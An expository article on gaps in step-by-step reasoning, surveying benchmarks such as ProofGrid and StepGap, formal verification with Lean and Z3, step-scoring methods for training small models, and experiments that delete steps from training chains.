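The second line follows, but it isn't clear how. The usual explanation is to multiply both sides of the first line by a on the left and by b on the right, then regroup:

$$a(ab)(ab)b = aeb$$

$$(aa)(ba)(bb) = ab$$

$$ba = ab$$

The last line holds because aa and bb both equal e.

Suppose a prover can regroup products and drop e freely but can use the assumption xx = e only once per step. It rejects the original jump because getting from line 1 to line 2 takes more than one use. It also rejects the last line of the explanation, which uses the assumption for both a and b. It accepts the explanation if that line is split in two, with (ba)(bb) = ab in between.

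There is a shorter repair. Multiplying line 1 by a on the left alone gives

$$bab = a$$

which uses the assumption once, for a. Multiplying this by b on the right gives ba = ab, which uses it once, for b. A single inserted line therefore closes the gap for this prover, while the natural explanation, with more lines, doesn't. A prover that can use the assumption twice needs no repair at all.

### Filling gaps in equational proofs

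Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a test of this kind of repair into ProofGrid. Each of its 200 problems has a list of equations and a proof that applies them to turn one expression into another. The expressions are strings of meaningless symbols, such as g(f(a), c), so knowledge of mathematics helps little. The researchers removed a run of steps from a random place in each proof and marked the gap. A model has to write the missing lines and name the equations behind each one, with a limit of two per line. If no sequence of lines can fill the gap, the correct answer is an empty list.

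The gaps are large, averaging 11.7 steps in original proofs that average 18.9, and the longest is 31 steps. Seven of the 200 gaps can't be filled. One unfillable gap is followed by a line containing a symbol that none of the equations can introduce. A program checks every rewrite in a response.

| Accuracy | Models |
| --- | --- |
| 82% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 62% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 61% | GPT-5.2 |
| 49% | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 |
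| 48% | Grok 4 |
| 41% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 40% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 32% | o3 |
| 27% | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| 18% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 17% | Claude Opus 4 |
| 15% | DeepSeek-R1-0528, o4-mini |
| 7% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 6% | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 5% | o3-mini |
| 4% | Magistral |
| 3% | GPT-4o, Hermes 4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 1% | GPT-4.1, Grok 3 |

The margins of error are 5 to 7 percentage points for the leading models. The scores date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. A program that always returned an empty list would score 3.5%, and the bottom six models scored about the same or lower. Accuracy fell as the gaps and the list of equations got longer, and across all models it was close to zero when both were long.

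Some models labeled gaps unfillable too readily. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each did so for more than 150 gaps, with a median confidence of 4 out of 5. Their explanations often cited the problem's complexity, which is no evidence that a gap can't be filled. GPT-5.2 was much better calibrated at the top of the scale. When it gave the highest confidence rating, which the researchers read as 95%, its accuracy was within one percentage point of that.

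Mechanical checking accepts unexpected repairs if they are correct. Gemini 3 Pro correctly filled one 23-step gap with a 35-step route, which a comparison with the deleted text would probably have marked wrong. But mechanical checking doesn't prevent padding, because a circular route passes if every line is correct. Several models wrote proofs that went in circles, including 64 of the 154 that Magistral produced.

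### Evidence gaps in question answering

Most reasoning chains are in ordinary language and draw on facts as well as logic. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, apply an entailment test to multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The model being checked alternates between reasoning and searching. A step has no gap if the evidence retrieved so far entails its claim:

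$$e_1 \cup e_2 \cup \dots \cup e_i \vDash \text{claim}_i$$

Here eⱼ is the evidence from step j. Everything else is a gap, and each type has its own repair:

- Contradicted claim: the evidence conflicts with the claim, and the model should retract it.
- Irrelevant evidence: the evidence is about the wrong person, thing or relation, and the model should search again.
- Missing bridge: the evidence is relevant but doesn't yet entail the claim, and the model should search for the connecting fact.

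Only a missing bridge resembles a skipped step, and even there the repair usually brings in a new fact from outside.

StepGap checks a step in up to five stages. A language model handles the first three, and the last two use a smaller model trained to judge whether one passage entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

1. Does the step address the right subject and relation? If not, the label is a contradicted claim.
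2. If the step asserts that the answer can't be determined, does the evidence bear that out?
3. Is the retrieved document about the right subject, and does it contain a relevant quotation of 5 to 20 words?
4. Does the quotation entail the claim? If it does neither that nor contradict it, the label is a missing bridge.
5. If a final answer has no quotation to support it, does any earlier evidence entail it?

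The stages don't quite implement the definition. The last two compare a claim with one passage at a time, so they could label a correct combination of two facts as a gap. For example, if one document names a film's director and another gives that director's birthplace, only the two together entail where the film's director was born. The stages can also miss a real gap, because an intermediate step passes when the third stage finds no quotation for it.

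Two people labelled 181 steps from 82 questions, and a third settled disagreements. StepGap's F1 for detecting gaps was 72.0, against 70.1 for a version that used a language model at every stage, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Both scores are lower than the F1 of about 74 that a checker would get by flagging every step, since 59% of the steps had a gap. Of the steps StepGap flagged, 71% had a gap, which is only slightly better than the 59% expected from flagging at random.

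Ji and colleagues instead base their argument on StepGap's design. Removing any stage lowered StepGap's score, but removing three of four stages from the language-model version raised that version's score, which suggests that its stages were compensating for each other's errors. StepGap also found a gap in 12 of the 13 chains that reached the right answer. The researchers think these chains got there by luck, though some of the gaps could be false alarms.

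The evaluation is weakest on missing bridges, the type of gap that matters most here. Only 9 of the 181 steps had one, and the two annotators agreed on that label much less than on the others (a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.68 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Using the labels as a reward during reinforcement learning had mixed effects. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, it raised average accuracy on three sets of questions from 32.1% to 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 28.1% to 25.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had tuned the size of the rewards on Qwen, which may explain the difference.

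### Translating ordinary chains into logic

Other systems translate each written step into a formula and hand it to a solver. *VeriCoT* (2025) uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A step follows from its premises if they can't all be true together with the step's negation. *LogicTrack* (2026) runs such a check while the model is still writing. The model has to write each step's context, explanation and new conclusion separately, and later steps can use a conclusion that passes.

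A model can also write its steps in a formal notation from the start. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes each step with the premises or earlier steps that the step relies on, a single rule and a single new conclusion. This records the links between steps and premises that Mukherjee and colleagues had models recover afterwards.

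Checking a prose chain this way depends on translating its steps correctly. *Safe* (2025), which turns steps into Lean statements, includes "failed formalization" among its possible verdicts and warns that geometry and combinatorics may be hard to express in Lean. The dice problem is a combinatorics problem, and if the translation of "15 + 1 = 16" failed, a reader could learn nothing about the missing count from the verdict.

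Translation can also repair a gap by accident. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that a single written step often contains several operations, such as a substitution, the expansion of a definition and the introduction of a new fact. FaithSieve therefore has a language model split each step, without changing its logic, before Lean checks it. But a model asked to spell out a step can easily supply an operation that the author never wrote, and Lean would then accept the repaired step.

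A Lean proof can also skip steps, because Lean has automated commands that can prove several written claims at once. The proof may then pass without containing anything that corresponds to the intermediate claims. *LeanPRM* (2026), which pairs Lean proofs with prose explanations, forbids this in its prompt. Each Lean line needs its own explanation, which can't describe a stronger or more detailed argument than the line proves.

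Even an accurate translation may use the wrong logic. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) used fixed rules to convert 187 questions from a reasoning benchmark into Lean. Lean's results matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. The benchmark counts a statement as false when it doesn't follow from the given facts and rules, but in classical logic, failing to derive a statement doesn't prove its negation. A chain that concludes "the cat is not nice" because no rule makes it nice is therefore complete by the benchmark's standard but has a gap in classical logic.

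### Errors and missing justification in olympiad proofs

Graders of competition proofs work without a translation and must distinguish false claims from true but unsupported ones. The grading prompt in *RefGrader* (2025) asks separately whether the intermediate statements are accurate and whether each step follows from earlier ones, then requires a list of every error, gap or fallacy.

Models don't always distinguish a claim that lacks justification from one that is false. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) presents ProofGrader, a grader based on OpenAI's o3. Compared with expert scores, it was too generous by more than one point on 10.8% of solutions and too harsh by more than one point on 12.2%. The researchers also read 50 solutions on which at least two of its runs missed the expert score by two points or more. In some of these, the proof depended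 on a false general claim. ProofGrader treated this as missing justification and gave partial credit, although the claim could not be justified and the whole argument failed.

A bounded prover, like V, rejects both false steps and steps that are too large. In a formal setting, finding intermediate lines that the prover accepts shows that the step had a gap, and finding a case where the premises hold but the conclusion doesn't shows that the step was false. Neither search is certain to succeed within a given time.

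### Step size

Logical consequence alone does not limit how large a step can be. Alama and Kahle observe that a checker with unlimited computing power would classify the fundamental theorem of calculus as an obvious consequence of the axioms of set theory.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran into this problem with ProofGrid. One of its proof languages lets a model state that a formula follows from a list of others, and a solver checks whether it does. The researchers like this format because mathematicians write in much the same way, asserting that a claim follows and leaving readers to verify it. But OpenAI's models would list all the premises and conclude the goal in a single step. The language now allows at most five formulas per step. A model could still get around this limit by merging premises a few at a time into one long formula, but the researchers never saw one do so.

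The number of premises is a crude measure of a step's size. In the group example, ab = ba follows from four statements: multiplication is associative, ex = x, xe = x, and xx = e. A cap of five premises would allow the entire proof as one line. The equational task is stricter because each equation a line cites permits only one replacement.

Davis's limit would exclude the group proof, but it doesn't match people's sense of difficulty either. Alama and Kahle give the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if ... then". It is always true and contains no general statements, so it counts as obvious under Davis's limit, yet few people see at a glance why it holds. The limit also does not count "4 is even" as obvious.

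Detail that a prover doesn't need can also matter to readers. Mizar comes with tools that suggest how to compress a finished proof, but Alama and Kahle caution that deleting a line the checker doesn't need may make the proof harder to understand. They give the example of a mathematics teacher who rejects an unjustified equation from a student and, five minutes later, accepts the same equation from a colleague.

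## A gap as a jump too large for a given reader

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), most of the nine research mathematicians studied accepted proofs with missing pieces from a colleague but were more critical of the same proofs from a student. The researchers wrote three short proofs of the kind found in a first course on proof, then removed pieces from each, such as the definitions of new variables. The mathematicians judged the shortened proofs first as a colleague's lecture material and then as a student's work. Five of the nine said the colleague's gaps weren't much of a problem. One of them thought it good for a textbook to omit such a step, because students then have to work out why it holds. Another would have accepted one of the shortened proofs from a student of real analysis but not from a beginner.

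Everyone saw the colleague's version first, so some of the extra severity may come from reading a proof twice. The results also don't depend only on who has to follow the proof. The colleague's lecture was for beginners, who would need the missing pieces more than the mathematicians did. A marker wants evidence that the student, as the author, could fill the gap. With training data, what matters is whether the model learning from a chain can follow it. This is the standard R in the amended definition of a gap, which the original pairwise test left out.

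### Gaps that experts leave on purpose

Experts can have good reasons to skip steps. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, separates three kinds of gap, which Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, restates as follows:

- Inferential gap: the argument that the author has in mind is not a proof.
- Untraversed gap: the author has not checked directly that each claim follows from earlier ones by basic inferences.
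- Enthymematic gap: the author has a full argument in mind but doesn't write all of it down.

Enthymematic gaps make communication more efficient. Leaving out routine steps that readers can easily supply makes the new ideas easier to see. Hamami sets three conditions for such a gap: the written step doesn't stand on its own, the author has verified a chain of inferences that would fill the gap, and readers can easily rebuild that chain from shared background knowledge.

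In a paper for combinatorics specialists, the jump to "15 + 1" in the dice solution would meet all three conditions, but in a training set two of them are doubtful. A model that wrote "15 + 1" may never have counted the sums, which would leave the gap untraversed. A small student model may also lack the background to rebuild the count.

Hamami also considers a much stricter standard, under which a step has a gap unless the author supplies a formal derivation. Nearly every ordinary proof would then be full of gaps, including those that mathematicians regard as complete. Standards also change over time. Euclid's proofs take some facts from the diagram. Knowledgeable readers accepted this for about two thousand years, but modern mathematicians count it as a gap.

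Writing for experts takes practice. In *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a new PhD student and his supervisor about a research paper the pair had written together. The student's first draft was very detailed, and they revised it over two years.

### Scoring each step for a small model

Small language models need far more help than expert mathematicians do. *Learning What to Learn*, from June 2026, adapts solutions for two of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B. Each model first attempts each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems 64 times. A problem is hard for a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's attempts succeed, which gives 1,988 hard problems for Qwen and 1,185 for Llama. A larger model, qwen-plus, writes solutions to the hard problems, and each step then receives three scores.

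- Importance: a judge model compares the solution with and without the step. It rates how much the deletion damages the remaining argument for the correct answer, from 0 (almost no effect) to 1 (the argument breaks), in quarters.
- Jumpiness: the judge reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and rates how much connecting reasoning is missing before it. On this scale, also in quarters, 0 is a smooth move, 0.5 means that some of the bridge is missing, and 1 means that the step is almost disconnected from what came before. The first step always gets 0.
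- Difficulty: the small model's own average surprise at the words of the step.

Under the prompts for importance and jumpiness, the judge may not fill in missing logic itself. This precaution is sensible because a strong model could fill most gaps in a grade-school solution without detecting them.

The difficulty score needs no judge:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(w_t \mid q, P, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

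Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the step, and p is the probability the small model assigns to each one, given the question q, the earlier steps P and the part of the step already written. The score is the supervised fine-tuning loss for one step, averaged over its tokens. It is 0 if the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if every probability is one half.

The researchers call a step difficult if it scores above the model's average loss on solutions to its hard problems. That average is 0.99 for Qwen and 1.26 for Llama, equivalent to giving every token a probability of about 0.37 and 0.28, respectively. Half the tokens in Qwen's solutions have a loss of 0.08 or less, so a few surprising words can raise an otherwise easy step above the average, and the score doesn't distinguish hard reasoning from unusual phrasing.

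### Five operations

A step counts as important or jumpy if its score is above 0.5. The three scores together determine what happens to it.

| Important? | Jumpy? | Difficult? | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | No | Keep the step unchanged |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Expand it by adding the missing intermediate reasoning |
| Yes | No | Yes | Localize it |
| No | No | No | Compress it to its core meaning |
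| No | Yes to at least one of the two | | Drop it |

Localizing a step means rewriting it in an easier form and also making it a separate training example, in which the small model receives the question and the earlier steps and has to write only that step. An expanded step also gets its own example if it is difficult.

The method expands a step only if the jump before it is larger than 0.5, so a moderate gap can stay. Drop removes the step after a jump, which an insertion-only repair can't do. This could open a new gap before the next step, but the published algorithm works from left to right and judges each step against the chain as already rewritten, so the next jumpiness score can reflect the deletion.

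The paper's worked example is about Carla, who drank three times as much soda as water, minus 6 ounces, and 54 ounces of liquid in total. How much of it was water? These are the scores for Llama:

| Step | Importance | Jumpiness | Difficulty | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up s = 3w − 6 and w + s = 54 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | Localize |
| Substitute: w + (3w − 6) = 54 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.34 | Localize |
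| Simplify: 4w − 6 = 54 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 | Keep |
| Solve: 4w = 60, so w = 15 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.28 | Localize |
| Check: 15 + 39 = 54 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | Compress |

The most difficult step mostly restates the question, which suggests that the score partly reflects the many ways to begin a solution. The three localized steps keep their original wording in the rewritten chain, so localizing them only adds three training examples. The rewritten chain omits the check. No step makes a large enough jump to expand, so this example of the method contains no filled gap. Localize was also the most frequent operation across the hard problems for both models, ahead of Expand and Compress.

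### What each operation contributes

To measure the effect of the operations, the researchers removed them in turn and retrained the models. Each model learned from medium-difficulty solutions, then from the rewritten hard ones, and then through reinforcement learning. A second round added teacher-written corrections for problems the model had failed completely. The accuracy figures below are averages over five tests after both rounds. Pass@8 was measured after the initial fine-tuning and estimates how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds.

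| Hard solutions used | Qwen pass@8 | Qwen accuracy | Llama pass@8 | Llama accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five operations | 79.23 | 49.69 | 85.63 | 48.53 |
| Without Expand | 75.11 | 43.89 | 83.47 | 45.69 |
| Without Localize | 74.86 | 44.35 | 84.29 | 46.22 |
| Without Compress and Drop | 78.35 | 47.67 | 82.33 | 42.07 |
| Raw solutions | 75.03 | 44.04 | 82.06 | 40.18 |

Without Expand, Qwen lost 5.8 percentage points and finished slightly below its score on the raw solutions, so the other four operations apparently didn't help it on their own. Llama lost only 2.8 points without Expand, but it lost 6.5 when the low-value steps stayed in. So filling in large jumps mattered more for Qwen, while cutting text mattered more for Llama. We would expect a difference like this if gaps depend on the reader. But the two models also had different hard problems and difficulty cutoffs,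 so they weren't learning from the same chains.

I would trust the direction of these results more than their size.

The paper gives no margins of error and lists only one random seed. A third round of training lowered Qwen's score from 49.69 to 42.66, more than removing any of the operations did. The 5.8-point effect is also surprisingly large for Expand, which was one of the rarer operations. After the initial fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, rewriting the hard solutions had raised average accuracy only from 42.11 to 42.94 for Qwen and from 38.03 to 39.65 for Llama. The pass@8 scores at that stage, however, show the same split between the models, with Qwen hurt more by losing Expand and Llama by losing Compress and Drop.

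### Judging a jump on someone else's behalf

The method is only partly tailored to the student model. Only the difficulty score comes from the student itself. Jumpiness is a larger model's estimate of what "a small language model" could follow, and the prompt doesn't name or describe the student. The researchers acknowledge that their data may inherit the teacher's biases.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measure the value of a step from the behaviour of the model that has to use it. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from there:

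$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = P(y = y^*)$$

Here x is the question, c is the chain up to token t, y is the model's eventual answer and y* is the correct one. The researchers estimate the potential by sampling 128 continuations. If 32 of the 128 sampled before a step are correct, and 96 of the 128 sampled after it are, the step raises the estimated potential from 0.25 to 0.75.

In one competition problem, a small Qwen2.5 model had to find two unknowns, s and t. Deriving the equations and solving them for s raised the potential only slightly, although it looks like the hard part. Substituting s into an earlier equation to get t, then adding the two, raised it much more. A person repairing this chain would probably have added explanation to the first part, when the model needed more help with the second. A large language model might do better, since its difficulties may resemble a small model's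 more than a person's do, but this example is a reason to test that before relying on its jumpiness scores.

The potential is also limited, because it can stay the same across a step that the chain needs. An unchanged potential shows only that the model can reliably produce the step. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a model may be able to do a long multiplication every time and still need to write it out.

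### Partial chains given to weaker models

If a jump is too large for one model and not for another, the stronger model's steps should help the weaker one across. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate the idea with an identity:

$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n^2 + 3n + 1)^2$$

Someone who knows the identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² can find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 in one line, as 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. The same line seems unjustified to a reader who doesn't know the identity.

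They tested this on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. Qwen3-0.6B received the start of a reasoning chain written by the much larger Qwen3-32B or by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family, and had to finish it. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B continued from part of the tidy solution that Qwen3-235B writes after its long reasoning. Even the first 20% of a chain significantly improved accuracy and let the weaker models solve problems they had previously failed. Chains from Qwen3-32B helped Qwen3-0.6B more than those from GPT-OSS-20B, but both improved its accuracy.

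Once they had the opening, the weaker models could evidently do much of the remaining reasoning, which fits the idea that a few particular steps were too hard for them. This is only indirect evidence about gaps, because the models received the start of a chain rather than a missing piece from its middle, and they had no additional training. The results with small fractions of a chain are the most informative, since a long enough piece of a successful chain will contain the answer.

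### Why a jump is expensive to learn

Learning from a chain with missing steps can be much harder than the number of missing steps suggests. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, study a task simple enough to show why. The input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of them all. A full chain writes out the running products:

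$$x_1,\quad x_1x_2,\quad x_1x_2x_3,\quad \dots$$

For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the full chain is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, and its last entry is the answer. Omitting every other product leaves +1, +1, −1. Each entry after the first then includes two new factors instead of one.

A network that starts with no knowledge of the task has to discover which factors those are. Suppose there are 20 variables. (This count is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.) In the full chain, each entry is the previous one times a single unknown variable, so there are 20 candidates. With every other product missing, the network has to find a pair, and there are

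$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

of those. Leaving out two products in a row makes it 1,140 triples. A network that sees only the final answer, and doesn't know how many variables count towards it, faces 2²⁰ possible subsets, or just over a million.

The network also can't find the pair one variable at a time. Suppose the missing factor is x₂x₃ and the network tries x₂ alone. The two agree only when x₃ is +1, which happens half the time, so x₂ alone does no better than a coin flip. In the full chain, x₂ has an entry to itself, and the right guess matches every time. The examples contain enough information to identify the pair, and a program that tested all 190 candidates would need only a dozen or so examples to rule out nearly all the wrong ones. But a neural network learns through small adjustments that improve its predictions, and finding just one of the two variables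 doesn't improve them.

Tsilivis and colleagues use "leap" to mean the number of factors the network must discover at once. The leap is 1 for the full chain, 2 for the chain that skips every other product, and the length of the list for an answer with no chain. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on lists of 15 numbers. Full chains made up 10% of the examples, skipping chains another 10%, and bare answers the remaining 80%. Accuracy started at chance, 50%. It jumped to 55% when the network learned the full chains, because it then wrote a correct full chain a tenth of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Much later, it jumped to 60% when the network also learned the skipping chains. The two kinds of chain were equally common, so frequency can't explain the delay.

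The delay affected reinforcement learning with a penalty on long answers. When this training started from the network after 50,000 training steps, it produced a model that was accurate and brief. When it started from the network after 5,000 steps, it failed because the network had not yet learned the shorter chains. So the same omission was too large a jump for the network early in training but manageable later.

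Language models have prior knowledge, which limits how far the result applies to them. A model that has read thousands of counting problems may have one strong candidate for what belongs between "the sums run from 2 to 16" and "15 + 1", while an untrained network would have many.

### No single complete chain

If what counts as a gap depends on the reader, so does the ideal chain C*. The line that counts the 15 sums fills a gap for a beginner but is padding for a combinatorics teacher. Llama scored 6.5 points lower when low-value steps stayed in its training data, which suggests that padding can do harm, and some developers deliberately shorten chains for strong models.

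Writing a separate version for each reader takes a lot of work. Qwen's hard solutions average 7.36 steps, so scoring every step for importance and jumpiness takes roughly 27,000 ratings from the judge, before any rewriting, for one student and fewer than 2,000 grade-school problems. The student also changes as it trains, as the transformer did between 5,000 and 50,000 training steps, so a chain adapted to the model at the start may contain too much detail by the end.

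Researchers who repair a dataset once and use it for every student avoid these drawbacks by setting one level of detail, whether or not they chose it deliberately. A test that marks the position of each gap in advance also sets one level of detail. On such a test, a repair model that leaves "15 + 1" as it is gets the same score whether the intended reader is the teacher or the beginner.

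## Whether leaving steps out harms a model

Before they built CoT-Bridge, Xu and colleagues tested whether gaps harm a student model by deleting steps from its training solutions and measuring how much worse it did. They treated each line of a MetaMathQA solution as a step and made four damaged copies of the data. For three copies, they removed one, two or three randomly chosen intermediate steps from each solution, if it had enough. For the fourth, they removed all the intermediate steps. They always kept the last step, which explains the answer.

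### Deleting steps from short solutions

The student was Llama3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on each version of the data for 200 updates and measured its accuracy on GSM8K every ten updates.

| Steps removed per solution | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Average of the last ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.63 | 70.51 | 69.4 |
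| One | 62.77 | 66.64 | 64.7 |
| Two | 60.35 | 61.79 | 56.4 |
| Three | 39.80 | 48.37 | 35.7 |
| All | 13.65 | 17.66 | 16.1 |

*Mind the Gap* reports a headline loss of 27.83 percentage points from removing three steps, based on the last checkpoints. Comparing the best checkpoints gives about 22 points, and comparing the averages gives about 34. If training had stopped ten updates earlier, the loss would have been 41 points, because the score of the student with three steps missing rose from 27.45 to 39.80 in the final ten updates. Random variation in the choice of test problems accounts for an error of only about 1.4 points, so most of that rise must come from unstable training. Each version was trained only once.

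The order of the results is much more reliable than their size. At all 19 checkpoints from update 20 onwards, the student trained on complete solutions did best, and every further deletion made the score worse.

The training was short. Its 200 updates, with 128 solutions each, covered 25,600 of MetaMathQA's 395,000 examples, whereas Xu and colleagues' main experiments went through the whole dataset three times. More training might have narrowed the differences, but there is little sign of this in the curves. The student trained on solutions with three steps missing had already reached 40.33 by update 50 and mostly scored lower after that.

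Random deletion is also a poor imitation of how people skip steps, because it is as likely to remove the central calculation as an unnecessary remark. In the full dice chain, it could remove the count of 15 sums or the reminder that the dice have eight sides. The experiment mixes these two kinds of deletion, so it can't show how much each one harms the model. The deletions were also large relative to the solutions. Grade-school problems often take only a few steps, so deleting three lines could remove most of the reasoning.

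### Students that learn to write too little

Before any fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B scored 54.15 on GSM8K when its prompt included four worked examples, though the marking was slightly more lenient than in the deletion experiment. The student trained on solutions with three steps missing finished well below that score, and the one trained on bare answers finished 40 points below it. Even allowing for the difference in marking, training on the damaged solutions made the model worse at something it could already do.

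The likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model how much to write as well as what to write. A student trained only on final lines learns to produce only final lines, and must then do all the arithmetic internally. Skipped steps may harm a student in two ways: it may be unable to work out what belongs in a gap, which makes the jump hard to learn, and it may pick up the habit of skipping steps that it needs. Xu and colleagues' experiment measures the two harms together.

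A later experiment in the same paper deleted steps more selectively. Xu and colleagues took chains that CoT-Bridge had repaired, removed the inserted steps from one part of each chain, and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model. These are the results on NuminaMath-CoT, averaged over six tests:

| Inserted steps removed | Number removed | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 56.26 |
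| Those at the beginning | 694,887 | 53.89 |
| Those in the middle | 906,168 | 52.85 |
| Those at the end | 31,115 | 53.22 |

Every deletion lowered the average, but the sizes of the drops are hard to believe. Removing 31,115 closing steps, which can affect at most 4% of the solutions, lowered it almost as much as removing 906,168 steps from the middle. Scores in this set-up probably vary by a few points from one training run to the next. Closing steps could instead be unusually valuable, but that is less likely because removing them on MetaMathQA lowered the score by only 0.78 points.

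Removing the lowest-scoring insertions also gave mixed results. When Xu and colleagues removed inserted steps that a process reward model had scored below 0.1, accuracy on NuminaMath-CoT fell from 56.26 to 55.04. On MetaMathQA, removing inserted steps scored below 0.3 raised accuracy from 45.91 to 46.40.

Student models can also learn to skip steps without getting worse. *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024) describes a method that first gets a model to skip steps, since models have no built-in incentive to do so, and then encourages skipping over several rounds of training. On three tasks, the resulting models used fewer steps and were just as accurate. Training on easy problems with a mixture of full and shortened solutions also seemed to help with harder ones.

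That mixture is an important difference from Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the student trained only on damaged solutions. A student that has both versions can learn the reasoning from the full solution and the shortcut from the one with missing steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a transformer on products of +1s and −1s, and it mastered the full chains long before the ones with every other product missing.

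### Deleting steps from long chains

Short textbook-style solutions contain few unnecessary steps. Reasoning models write much longer chains, in which they try ideas, abandon them and check their work, so many of the steps may be unnecessary.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* with two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both wrote chains for the same roughly 500,000 math problems, and the researchers kept only chains with the correct answer. They split each chain at blank lines, line breaks, question marks and full stops, so a step is roughly a sentence. In a sample covering the same 100 problems, DeepSeek-R1's chains averaged 260 steps and gpt-oss's 113.

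The researchers then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every chain and retrained the students from scratch. For both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, students of gpt-oss lost much more accuracy than students of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-R1 students lost very little and improved on some tests. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers also deleted 20% and 30% of the steps, and the difference between the teachers remained. After the 20% deletion, the DeepSeek-R1 student's score on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 24.5% by about 1.2 percentage points, a relative gain of 5%.

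The number of missing steps can't explain the contrast. Judging by the sample, a 10% cut removes about 26 steps from a typical DeepSeek-R1 chain and about 11 from a gpt-oss chain, yet the students trained on gpt-oss chains were the ones harmed.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of steps each teacher writes. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, sort the steps into four types, and its labels matched human experts' labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

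| | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that propose a new idea | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that deduce something from the current line of thought | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that one proposal directly follows another | 53% | 34% |

The remaining steps check earlier work or abandon a line of thought. DeepSeek-R1 often raises an idea and moves on without working it out, and its student models learn to do the same. In one example, a student model had to find where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. It suggested solving the problem numerically, then suggested that the special point might map to itself, that the point might be the same after rotation, and that it might lie at 60 degrees from the axis. It pursued none of these ideas before starting again with the geometry. Deleting any one of them would leave the rest of the chain just as easy to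 follow.

Under the definitions based on logical consequence, deleting text creates a gap only if a later step relied on that text. Random deletion from a chain full of abandoned ideas creates few gaps for its length, so the DeepSeek-R1 results don't count against the claim that gaps harm a model. The gpt-oss results support that claim, because more of gpt-oss's steps build on earlier ones.

But the two sets of chains differ in wording as well as redundancy, and DeepSeek-R1's text is easier to predict. After training, about three quarters of the tokens in its chains had a loss below 0.1, so deleting a random sentence often removes text the student was learning very little from. This would also make the student less sensitive to deletion, whether or not the sentence mattered to the argument.

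Length alone is a poor guide to what can be left out. When Li and colleagues dropped the longest 20% of DeepSeek-R1's chains, the average score of Qwen3-8B on five tests fell from 57.4% to 54.5%. When they instead dropped the 20% with the largest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", the score rose to 59.4%. The longest chains may include many of the solutions to the hardest problems, in which case removing them would do more harm. Hwang and colleagues found that student models do slightly better without the middle of long chains, which is consistent with these results if most of the abandoned ideas are in the middle.

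### How many steps a model needs to reach its answer

Researchers can also delete steps after training, when a model is using its own chain to answer a question. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest part of a chain that still leads a model to the right answer. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of math problems.

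A shortened chain T has to pass two tests. The first is sufficiency. The researchers give the model the question and T, prompt it to state its answer immediately, and repeat this five times:

$$\text{Sufficiency}(T) = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{5}$$

Sufficiency alone would be too easy to satisfy, because the single sentence "The answer is 16" would pass. The second test, attainability, therefore measures whether the model could plausibly have written T itself. It uses perplexity (PPL), which measures how surprising a model finds a text, and is e raised to the average loss per token. If x is the question, o is the original chain and a is the correct answer stated straight away, then

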